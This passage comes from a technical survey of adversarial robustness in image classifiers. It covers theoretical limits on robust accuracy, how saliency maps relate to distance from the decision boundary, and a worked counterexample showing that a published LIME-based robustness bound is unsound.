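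The guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ changes, because the same formula gives a negative number at 8/255 for every possible U. A simple classifier shows that this weakness is real. Suppose the data fill the cube evenly and the class depends only on whether one particular pixel is above 0.5. Changing the other pixels doesn't help an ℓ∞ attacker, so a budget of 8/255 can change the class of only about 6% of the images.

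High dimension alone doesn't make images vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging every MNIST digit by repeating each pixel in a b × b block raises the ℓ2 limit by exactly a factor of b, the same factor by which the images' ℓ2 norms grow. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values, and found the photographs far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers U.

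Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume instead, according to Shafahi and colleagues, that a generative model produces the images from random Gaussian vectors. If a classifier assigns half of these vectors, by probability, to some other class, then at least 97.7% of random vectors lie within distance 2 of that half. How far the image moves depends on how much the generator stretches distances, so the limit is tight only if the generator turns small moves into small image changes. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) extends isoperimetric limits from Euclidean distance to every ℓp norm.

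### When an attacker can move two classes onto each other

Bhagoji and colleagues derived a limit without assuming anything about the shape of the data. If two images from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker with budget ε can move both to the midpoint. The model assigns a single class to that point, so it gets at least one of the two images wrong. Suppose a data set has ten images from each of two classes, and three such pairs can be formed without using any image twice. Every classifier then makes at least three errors in 20, an adversarial error of at least 15%.

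For a finite data set, the largest possible number of pairs gives the exact minimum error. For a continuous distribution, finding the pairs becomes an optimal-transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to match the probability of one class with that of the other. Matching two points costs 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost and the classes are equally common, the smallest adversarial error that any classifier can have is

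(1 − C)/2.

Suppose, for example, that two Gaussian classes have means μ and −μ, with ‖μ‖₂ = 2, and a standard deviation σ of 1 in every direction. Without an attack, the best boundary lies halfway between the means. Each mean is two standard deviations from the boundary, so the error is Q(2) ≈ 2.3%, where Q(t) = 1 − Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can shift every point by 1 towards the other class. The two means are then only 1 from the halfway boundary, and no classifier can separate the shifted classes with an error below Q(1) = 15.9%. The original boundary achieves exactly this error under the worst attack, because it fails only on points that were already on the wrong side or within 1 of it. The minimum is therefore 15.9%, and no certificate at distortion 1 can cover more than 84.1% of the inputs. In general, for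 budgets up to ‖μ‖₂, the minimum error is

Q((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).

At ε = 2 the classes coincide and every classifier is reduced to guessing.

For ℓ∞ attacks, the limit also depends on how the difference between the classes is distributed over the coordinates. If μ has length 2 but lies along a single coordinate, a budget of 8/255 raises the minimum error only from 2.3% to about 2.5%. If the same length is spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, each coordinate of μ is 0.036, and the attacker can cancel most of that, which raises the minimum error to about 40%. When the coordinates of μ vary in size, the best classifier changes with the budget, because coordinates where μ is smaller than the budget become useless. A classifier built for robustness then has to give up some accuracy on unattacked inputs.

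### More than two classes and other losses

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends this approach to the losses used to train networks. Earlier multiclass limits covered only the 0-1 loss, which for a classifier that outputs probabilities is one minus the probability of the correct class. The new results also cover cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of that probability), quadratic loss, and a family of losses between 0-1 and cross-entropy.

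For a finite data set, the method assigns each image the probability, between 0 and 1, that a classifier can guarantee for its correct class under attack. If an attacker can move several images from different classes to the same point, their numbers must add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities for all classes at that point add up to 1. The method chooses the numbers that give the lowest average loss. If an attacker can move three images from three classes to one point, each gets one third. The minimum cross-entropy is then log 3, or about 1.10, while the minimum 0-1 loss is about 0.67. The 0-1 value is also a valid lower bound on cross-entropy, but a loose one.

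These limits have been computed for three artificial classes of 20 points each in the plane, and for 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The MNIST calculations let at most two or three classes interact, which keeps the bound valid but can loosen it. The restriction made little difference at small budgets. The solver didn't converge for cross-entropy under ℓ∞ attacks with large budgets. The calculations show that the method works, but results from 200 digits are weak evidence about the limit for a real image classifier.

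### Are real classes far enough apart?

A common reply to all these results is that real image classes are much farther apart than the usual attack sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, says that concentration by itself likely does not explain adversarial examples in practice, since real data may lie close to a structured surface.

Measurements on image data sets support the reply. Huster and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distances on CIFAR-10 allow ℓ∞ changes more than six times the usual 8/255. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For ℓ∞ attacks, they found the classes so well separated that the limits were of little interest. For ℓ2 attacks, an attacker needed a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on the other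 two data sets. However, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at budgets above 1.5, so the networks failed at budgets far below the computed limit.

A finite sample can make classes look much better separated than they are. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, two random points from opposite classes are typically about 78 apart. A sample of 2,000 points per class would contain no pair within distance 2, so the pairing method would give a minimum error of zero at ε = 1, although the true value is 15.9%. Photographs vary in fewer directions than this noise, so the problem is probably milder for them, but nobody knows by how much. The measured distances are therefore weak evidence about new images.

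This uncertainty allows different conclusions about MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained digit classifiers are already near the fundamental limit, because their accuracy falls suddenly at a critical distortion, which doubles when the image size doubles. Bhagoji and colleagues found a clear gap between such networks and their computed limit at larger budgets. Both can be right if the limit computed from a sample overstates the distortion a classifier can withstand.

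The highest possible robust accuracy is at least the best certified accuracy, apart from sampling error. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it therefore lies between about 40% and 100%. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

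### The 2026 dimension hypothesis

If the data don't force networks to be so vulnerable, the cause must lie in what the networks learn. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that a network assigns far more inputs to each class than people would. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, and suggest that this set fills so much of the input space that every image lies close to it.

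To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. One of their two measures, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of input values and the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. It equals D if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary along a single line.

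| Model and input size | Participation ratio of the network's samples | Of natural images in a class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks (3,072 values) | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a model that matches images to text (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 |

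For CLIP, a meaningless string of letters gave about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack tended to have a lower participation ratio and a greater distance from random noise to the set. Robust ImageNet models showed the same pattern. For a few classes of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, samples that began as noise turned into recognisable images of horses, dogs or deer.

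These correlations are measured, but the claims that high dimension causes the vulnerability and that robustness requires lowering it are hypotheses. Salvatore and colleagues argue for the causal link with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the ℓ2 size of a change of 8/255 to every value, so the model doesn't explain attacks as small as real ones.

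The sampling method also weakens the evidence. If a network is easy to fool, the gradient search stops after a tiny change and the sample is still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network's 3,060. The standard network's high figure may therefore partly reflect how small a change is enough to fool it, which is the fact the figure is meant to explain. Also, none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the lower dimension without one causing the other.

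## What theory proves about explanations and distance to the decision boundary

The saliency map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise, but after adversarial training it often shows the outlines of the object in the picture, an effect the training was not designed to produce. A clean explanation might therefore be evidence that the decision boundary is far away. Several theorems relate explanations to the distance to the boundary, but none of them derives a lower bound on the minimal distortion from a good-looking explanation alone. They either start from robustness and draw conclusions about explanations, or need extra information about the network.

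### Alignment between an image and its saliency map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a saliency map matches the image itself. Take a two-class model with a single score Ψ, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Its alignment at an input x is

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖₂,

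where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. This is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and its saliency map, so it is largest when the two point in the same or opposite directions.

For a linear classifier without a bias, Ψ(x) = ⟨w, x⟩. The alignment's numerator is the size of the score and its denominator is the norm of the weights, so the alignment is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. For a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the logits, so the linearised distance equals the alignment computed from the gradient of the margin.

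Most networks do have biases. Etmann and colleagues proved that the margin of a ReLU network then splits into two parts,

g(x) = ⟨x, ∇g(x)⟩ + β(x),

where β(x) collects the contributions of all the biases. Dividing by the norm of the gradient and applying the triangle inequality gives

linearised distance ≤ α(x) + |β(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖₂.

The alignment and the bias term are on the larger side of this inequality, so together they form an upper bound. If both are small, the linearised distance must be small. If the alignment is large, nothing follows. (Computing the alignment from the predicted class's logit instead of the margin adds a third term to the right-hand side, which makes the bound looser still.)

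A linear classifier with two features shows that an input can have high alignment with its saliency map and still be close to the decision boundary. Let the weights be (1, 0) and the bias −0.99, and take the input x = (1, 0). The saliency map points in the same direction as the input, so the alignment is 1, the highest value possible for an input of that length. But the score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the boundary is 0.01 away. The theorem holds, but its upper bound on the distance is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, far above the true value. The boundary can also be far away when the alignment is low. With the same weights, a bias of 10 and the input (0, 1), the alignment is 0 and the distance is 10.

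Alignment also depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Subtracting 0.99 from the first feature of every input turns (1, 0) into (0.01, 0) and removes the need for a bias. The classifier makes the same decisions and the boundary is still 0.01 away, but the alignment drops from 1 to 0.01. Etmann and colleagues note this dependence on shifts, normalisation and colour space. Many image classifiers first subtract an average value from each pixel, so two evaluators could report different alignments for the same model.

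Splitting the margin also gives a lower limit on the linearised distance, which is the alignment minus the bias term. In the first example this limit is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is correct. But anyone who knows the bias term and the gradient can compute the linearised distance directly. For a non-linear network, that distance is only an estimate of the true distance to the boundary, and in the earlier one-input example it was fifty times too large.

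### Medians and individual images

The inequality suggests why robust networks might have aligned saliency maps. If the linearised distance is large and the bias term is small, the alignment has to be large. Etmann and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which makes a network more robust as the penalty gets stronger. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned an ImageNet network at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 images per network in three ways.

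On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance to the decision boundary also had a larger median alignment, whichever attack was used to estimate the distance. On MNIST, the median alignment rose with the median distance at first and then levelled off.

The results were different for individual images within a single network. In an MNIST network, images with a larger linearised distance also had a higher alignment. There was no visible correlation between the two in any of the trained ImageNet networks, so someone with one ImageNet model can't use alignment to tell which images are close to the boundary.

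Both ImageNet findings can be true. The dot product between an image and its normalised gradient was positive for about half the images and negative for the rest, with a median near zero. Alignment is the size of this dot product without its sign, so median alignment measures how widely the values spread around zero. That spread can grow from one network to the next without the size of the dot product indicating how far a particular image is from the decision boundary.

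Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets to how close each network is to a linear model. On ImageNet, the alignment made up less than 55% of the upper bound in the least robust network and almost 85% in the most robust. The penalty seems to have made these networks more nearly linear, which strengthened the link between alignment and distance. On MNIST, the bias term was tiny at first and grew once the median linearised distance passed about 2.4, where the alignment also levelled off. They tried only one method of making networks robust, so others might give a different pattern.

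The linearised distance correlated closely with the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack on both data sets. This supports using it as an estimate for these networks, which were unusually smooth, but doesn't make it a certificate.

### Agreement with the direction of the boundary

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares saliency maps with the decision boundary instead of the image. It uses the normal vector of the nearest piece of boundary, the direction perpendicular to that piece. In a linear model, the saliency map always points the same way as this normal, but in a ReLU network it may be perpendicular to the extension of some other piece that never comes near the input.

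Suppose that the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around x, and that x′ is the nearest boundary point. Wang and colleagues proved that

‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖,

where n is the boundary normal, scaled as the gradient at x′. Close agreement is guaranteed when the boundary is close, so it can't be a sign that the boundary is far away. Rearranging the inequality even gives a lower bound that grows with disagreement, since the distance must be at least the mismatch divided by λ. This has no practical use as a certificate, because measuring the mismatch requires the nearest boundary point, and whoever has that point already knows the distance. For ReLU networks a finite λ may not exist either, because the gradient jumps at the kinks.

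In their measurements, robust networks had much smaller mismatches. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 difference between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find was 8.48 for an ordinary network, 0.41 for a network trained against ℓ2 changes up to 3.0, and 1.61 for one trained against ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255. Some of this drop may come from smaller gradients rather than closer alignment. A difference of 8.48 shows that the vectors were not scaled to length 1, since two vectors of that length can differ by at most 2. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, and halving both gradients halves the difference between them even if the angle stays the same.

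### Attributions that add up to the logit

The gradient describes a function only at the input, so it can miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there gives the only feature a score of zero.

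Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline a, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a to x and multiplies by the change in each feature:

Iᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − aᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(a + t(x − a)) dt.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(a). This property is called completeness, and it follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the path.

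Completeness fixes only the sum of an attribution's values. An attribution that assigns the whole change in the model's output to the top-left pixel and zero to every other pixel is also complete, although it explains nothing.

### How much an attack must change the explanation

Because a complete attribution adds up to the logit, an attack can't change the logits without changing the attribution. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, turned this observation into a bound. Let I(x, c) be the attribution for the predicted class c and I(x, j) the attribution for the class j that the attacker wants. They measure the change in the explanation between x and x′ by

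D(x, x′) = ½ ( ‖I(x, c) − I(x′, c)‖₁ + ‖I(x, j) − I(x′, j)‖₁ ).

Their Proposition 1 states that if the model predicts j at x′, then

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ).

A successful attack must therefore change the two-class explanation by at least half the margin. The proof takes three steps:

- The change in each logit equals the sum of the changes in its attribution scores, so it is at most the ℓ1 change in the attribution. With integrated gradients, the baseline's own logit cancels as long as both inputs use the same baseline.
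- The margin between c and j has to fall from its original value to zero or below, so the drop in the logit of c plus the rise in the logit of j must be at least the original margin.
- The two ℓ1 changes must therefore add up to at least the margin, and D is half their sum.

The toy classifier from the first section meets the bound exactly. At (0.5, 0.6) its margin is 0.7, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give attributions of (1.0, 1.8) for class A and (−0.5, −0.6) for class B. After the attack moves the input to (0.4, 0.5), the attributions become (0.8, 1.5) and (−0.4, −0.5). The ℓ1 change is 0.5 for class A and 0.2 for class B, and half their sum is 0.35, half the margin.

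The guarantee depends on which classes' explanations are compared and on the norm. Earlier attacks fooled a classifier while leaving its explanation almost unchanged, but researchers examined the explanation for only one class. An attacker can leave the original class's attribution alone and raise the competing class's logit. Using the ℓ2 norm would also weaken the guarantee, because an attacker could spread the change thinly over all the pixels.

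Boopathy and colleagues then searched for attacks that disturb the explanation as little as possible. Most of their experiments use class activation maps, a coarser kind of attribution that is also complete up to a scaling factor. On CIFAR-10, raising the attacker's budget by 60% changed the smallest one-class disturbance they found by about 9%, but the smallest two-class disturbance by about 3%. For a small CIFAR-10 network, the median change in the explanation was 4.36, and the median bound from the inequality was 3.54.

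The proposition gives a lower bound on the change in the explanation, but not on the size of the attack, which doesn't appear on its right-hand side. Multiplying both logits of the toy classifier by 1,000 raises the required change in the explanation from 0.35 to 350, but changing each feature by just over 0.1 still flips the class.

### From a change in explanation to a distance

We still need a limit on how fast the explanation can change. The following derivation does not come from Boopathy and colleagues or any other paper cited here.

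Suppose that for any two inputs u and v within distance R of x,

D(u, v) ≤ K‖u − v‖.

If an attack δ shorter than R succeeds in reaching class j, the proposition and this assumption together give

½ g(x) ≤ D(x, x + δ) ≤ K‖δ‖,

where g is the margin of c over j. The attack must therefore have a size of at least g(x)/(2K), and

min( g(x)/(2K), R )

is a lower bound on the distortion needed to reach class j. Taking the smallest value over all competing classes gives a lower bound on the minimal distortion.

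This certificate is sound, but completeness also implies that it never beats the plain Lipschitz bound g(x)/L. The margin is the difference between two logits, and neither logit can change by more than the ℓ1 change in its attribution. For any u and v in the region,

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ ‖I(u, c) − I(v, c)‖₁ + ‖I(u, j) − I(v, j)‖₁ = 2D(u, v) ≤ 2K‖u − v‖.

So 2K is an upper limit on the slope of the margin. The local Lipschitz constant L is the smallest such limit, so L ≤ 2K and g(x)/(2K) ≤ g(x)/L. If K only limits changes measured from x, the same argument applies to the margin's average slope measured from x. In practice, the computed value of 2K might be smaller than a crude estimate of L, but then 2K is the better limit on the slope and can be used in the Lipschitz formula directly.

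For the toy classifier and ℓ∞ changes, the Lipschitz bound and the explanation-based bound are equal. Changing each feature by ε changes the attributions by at most 5ε and 2ε, so K is 3.5 and both bounds are 0.7/7 = 0.1. Adding 10x₁ to both logits does not change the margin, so L is still 7 and the Lipschitz bound is still 0.1. But the attributions can then change by up to 15ε and 10ε, so K rises to 12.5 and the explanation-based bound drops to 0.7/25 = 0.028.

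For some networks no finite K exists. Consider a logit equal to max(0, x₁ − x₂), with integrated gradients and a baseline of (0, 0). At (1.01, 1) the neuron is on along the whole path, and the attribution is (1.01, −1). At (1, 1.01) it is off along the whole path, and the attribution is (0, 0). The logit changes by 0.01 and the attribution by 2.01. Moving the two points closer together makes the ratio arbitrarily large, so the derived bound is zero, although the logit has a Lipschitz constant of only 2 for ℓ∞ changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes published attacks that exploit such jumps to change gradient-based attributions drastically while barely changing the prediction.

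An uninformative attribution that gives the entire logit to one pixel would avoid the jump. It keeps the ℓ1 change as small as completeness allows, and so yields the smallest possible K. The derived bound therefore does not improve just because an explanation is better.

Research on the stability of explanations gives no independent way to obtain K, because it mostly starts from the smoothness of the model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) studies methods that score a feature by removing it, and it assumes a model with a known Lipschitz constant. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that smooth models give similar explanations for similar inputs, but only with a certain probability, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case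 Attribution Deviations* (2023) bounds the change in an attribution directly, but it uses a first-order approximation and considers only input changes that leave the predicted class unchanged.

### Why robust networks have cleaner saliency maps

Theorists have had more success in showing why robustness leads to cleaner explanations. One argument assumes that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A change along the surface turns an image into another plausible image, while a change away from it adds something like static.

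Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call a model off-manifold robust if noise pointing away from the surface affects its output much less than noise in general. They proved that for very small Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to the model's gradient lying almost along the surface. Noise u with standard deviation σ changes the output by about ⟨∇f, u⟩, so the average squared change is about σ²‖∇f‖². When the noise is restricted to directions off the surface, only the off-surface part of the gradient contributes. Dividing the average squared change from off-surface noise by that from unrestricted noise therefore gives approximately the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part divided by the squared length of the whole gradient.

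They also proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of the data distribution, highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about its class. It is less certain why robust training should push a network toward such gradients. They argue that a penalty on the gradient applies equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart. Sensitivity off the surface has no such use, so training can remove it without reducing accuracy. They say they have no rigorous proof of this step.

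Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they strengthened the robustness term in training, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Over this range, the networks' gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the ideal classifier. With even stronger regularisation, the networks became insensitive along the manifold too, their accuracy fell steeply, and their gradients looked less like the diffusion model's. Alignment with the diffusion model therefore peaks at intermediate robustness, so a less aligned network may be either less or more robust than a well-aligned one.

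The theorem also does not constrain the distance to the boundary, because the ratio stays the same if the whole gradient grows or shrinks. If all the data in the earlier two-feature example lie on the horizontal axis, the gradient (1, 0) lies along the surface, but the boundary is still only 0.01 away.

A second explanation is that training against ℓ∞ changes favours sparse saliency maps, in which most pixels have values close to zero. This training acts like a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of ℓ∞. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ1 norms are 7 and 5, so the penalty favours (5, 0), which is nonzero for only one feature.

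In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the attack budget and the weight penalty shrink at matching rates. They proved that, in the limit, training produces a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest sum of the average ℓ1 norm of its gradient over the data and a measure of the network's complexity. The result covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for particular losses. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for several classes and some deeper networks but have not proved them.

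In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger networks behaved as the theory predicts. Training against larger ℓ∞ budgets produced sparser gradients with smaller ℓ1 norms. Even a small budget made the gradients clearly sparser while hardly affecting ordinary accuracy. Training against ℓ2 changes did not increase sparsity on the measure used, so sparse saliency maps are associated with ℓ∞ training, not with robustness in general. The penalty also acts on the average gradient over the data, whereas a certificate for one image needs a limit on the largest gradient anywhere around it.

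## A lower bound built from feature attributions, checked step by step

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, claim a kind of bound that the theorems above don't provide. They train an image classifier to rely less on pixels that an explanation method marks as suspicious, and they derive a lower bound on the minimal distortion, which this training is supposed to raise. The bound is unsound because it can exceed the size of a working attack, even for a linear classifier, where the true distance is easy to calculate. A repaired version is simple to state, but its proof doesn't need the explanations.

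Wang and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 2 January 2026. There seems to be no later version and no published reply.

### What LIME measures

The explanation method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It treats the classifier as a black box and explains one prediction at a time. For an image, it works in four steps:

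1. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. It makes many altered copies of the image, and in each one it switches off a random selection of patches by painting them a plain colour.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the patches that are on, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

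If zᵢⱼ is 1 when patch j is on in copy i and 0 when it is off, the last step chooses the numbers β that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ · ( f(copy i) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ )²,

where wᵢ is the weight of copy i. The coefficient βⱼ is the LIME score of patch j. Suppose an image has two patches and the classifier's output is 0.9 with both on, 0.3 with only the second on, 0.8 with only the first on, and 0.2 with both off. The fit is then exact, with scores of 0.6 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second.

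According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the standard software makes 1,000 copies of an image, which typically has about 100 patches, and fills each switched-off patch with its average colour. They proved that the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, and calculated those values for simple models. For a linear classifier with black as the replacement colour, a patch's score is the sum, over its pixels, of weight times brightness.

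A patch can therefore have a score of zero and still be very useful to an attacker. For example, a patch might have two pixels, both with brightness 0.5, whose weights are 5 and −5. Blacking out the patch leaves the logit unchanged, so the score is 0. But an attacker who lowers the first pixel by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03 reduces the logit by 0.3. Replacing the patch with its average colour also gives a score of 0, because the patch already has a uniform colour. More generally, Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important patch may have a score near zero if the replacement looks much like the original.

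Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that switching patches on and off can't explain everything. For example, it can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A model's designer can also exploit the altered copies that LIME uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes models that Slack and co-authors trained to discriminate on real data but behave differently on these copies, so the explanations look harmless.

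### From scores to a training method

Wang and colleagues call a feature spurious if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- its LIME score is larger in absolute value than a threshold τ;
- the gradient of the model's output with respect to the feature is larger in absolute value than a second threshold, written κ here;
- its LIME score varies by more than a third threshold when the input changes slightly.

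A feature can also have a large score or gradient for good reasons, such as the outline of a dog in a picture of a dog. To exclude such features, the researchers target only those that aren't also important to a well-trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The model's explanations therefore have to agree with those of another network, and no human judgement is involved. The formal rule omits this comparison and flags every feature that exceeds a threshold.

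It is also unclear whether a well-trained network's explanations are a guide to robustness. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between robust and non-robust models with LIME maps, using Inception-v3 as the robust model. But the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled Inception-v3 in the CLEVER experiments.

The features in the formulas are individual pixel values, but LIME normally scores patches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) emphasises that the regression uses the on–off variables, not the image itself. Giving every pixel its patch's score would make the flagged set depend on how the software divides the image, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that the areas LIME marks as relevant vary strongly with the division method. Scoring all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image separately would require more coefficients than the number of image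 copies LIME generates by default.

Once the rule has flagged a set of features, training changes in three ways. Masking sets the flagged features to zero in the training images. A gradient penalty adds the average squared gradient over the flagged features to the loss. Adversarial training adds the loss on examples made with FGSM, the one-step attack. The full objective is

ordinary loss + α · (loss on FGSM examples) + λ · (gradient penalty),

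where α and λ set the strength of the two additions. After each round of training, the method computes new LIME scores, flags features again and repeats the process until the results stabilise.

### The claimed bound and its proof

As before, let c be the predicted class and let gⱼ(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x) be its margin over class j. The claimed bound is

Δ(x) ≥ minⱼ gⱼ(x) / ‖∇f_c(x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖_q,

where m is 1 for flagged features and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The denominator is the norm of the predicted class's gradient after the flagged entries have become zero. The theorem assumes that every flagged feature has a LIME score of at most τ and a gradient of at most κ.

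The proof starts with a first-order approximation of the margin,

gⱼ(x + δ) ≈ gⱼ(x) + ∇gⱼ(x) · δ.

An attack that reaches class j has to bring the left-hand side to zero or below. If the approximation were exact, Hölder's inequality would then give

‖δ‖_p ≥ gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖_q.

Finally, the proof replaces the gradient of the margin with the gradient of f_c alone and sets its flagged entries to zero. The proof uses Hölder's inequality correctly, but the approximation and both replacements can make the result too large.

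The fraction above is the linearised distance, which is only an estimate for a non-linear network. Wang and colleagues assume the classifier is locally Lipschitz continuous, which would allow a valid bound, but their formula doesn't include the Lipschitz constant. They mention CLEVER as an inspiration, but unlike CLEVER, their bound uses the gradient at only one point.

An attacker can lower the logit of the predicted class or raise the logit of another class, and the denominator accounts only for the first. The two-feature classifier from the first section is linear, so the approximation is exact. Its logit for class A has gradient (2, 3). With nothing flagged, the claimed ℓ∞ lower bound is 0.7/5 = 0.14, which is larger than the true distance of 0.1.

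The claimed bound can be wrong by any amount. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit changes no probability or prediction, but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily. Subtracting 2x₁ + 3x₂ from both logits of the toy classifier makes the logit of A constant, so its gradient is zero and the claimed bound is infinite, but the boundary is still 0.1 away. Adding 10x₁ to both logits instead lowers the claimed bound to 0.7/15, or about 0.047.

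This works on large networks too. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the altered logits highlighted the upper-left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

The last replacement treats small gradient entries as zero, but in high dimensions, thousands of small entries can add up to much more than one large entry.

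### A counterexample in 3,072 dimensions

Take a CIFAR-10-sized image in which all 3,072 values are 0.5, and a linear classifier with two classes. The logit of the predicted class is

f_c(x) = 1 + (x₁ − 0.5) + 0.01 · [(x₂ − 0.5) + … + (x₃₀₇₂ − 0.5)],

and the competing logit is always 0. The margin at this image is 1. The approximation is exact here, and the competing class has no gradient to leave out, so only the deletion of entries can cause an error.

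Suppose the flagged set contains the 3,071 features with weight 0.01. Each has a gradient of 0.01, and if LIME scores every value separately with black as the replacement, each has a score of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With κ = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, all the theorem's assumptions hold. Deleting the flagged features leaves only the weight of 1, so the claimed ℓ∞ bound is 1/1 = 1.

An attacker who lowers every value by ε reduces the margin by

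ε · (1 + 3,071 × 0.01) = 31.71ε.

The margin reaches zero at ε = 1/31.71, or about 0.0315. No smaller change can bring it to zero, because this attack already moves every value in the direction that lowers the margin. The true minimal distortion is therefore about 8/255, the usual attack budget on CIFAR-10, and the claimed bound of 1 is almost 32 times too large. No valid image differs from the grey one by more than 0.5 in any value, so a bound of 1 would mean that no image belongs to the other class. But an entirely black image does, with a margin of about −14.9.

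The size of the error depends on the norm. For ℓ2 changes, the full gradient has length √(1 + 3,071 × 0.01²) = 1.143, so the true distance is 0.875 and the claimed bound of 1 is too large by only about 14%. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for general norms, but the FGSM and PGD attacks in their experiments are ℓ∞ attacks.

### How the flagged set controls the answer

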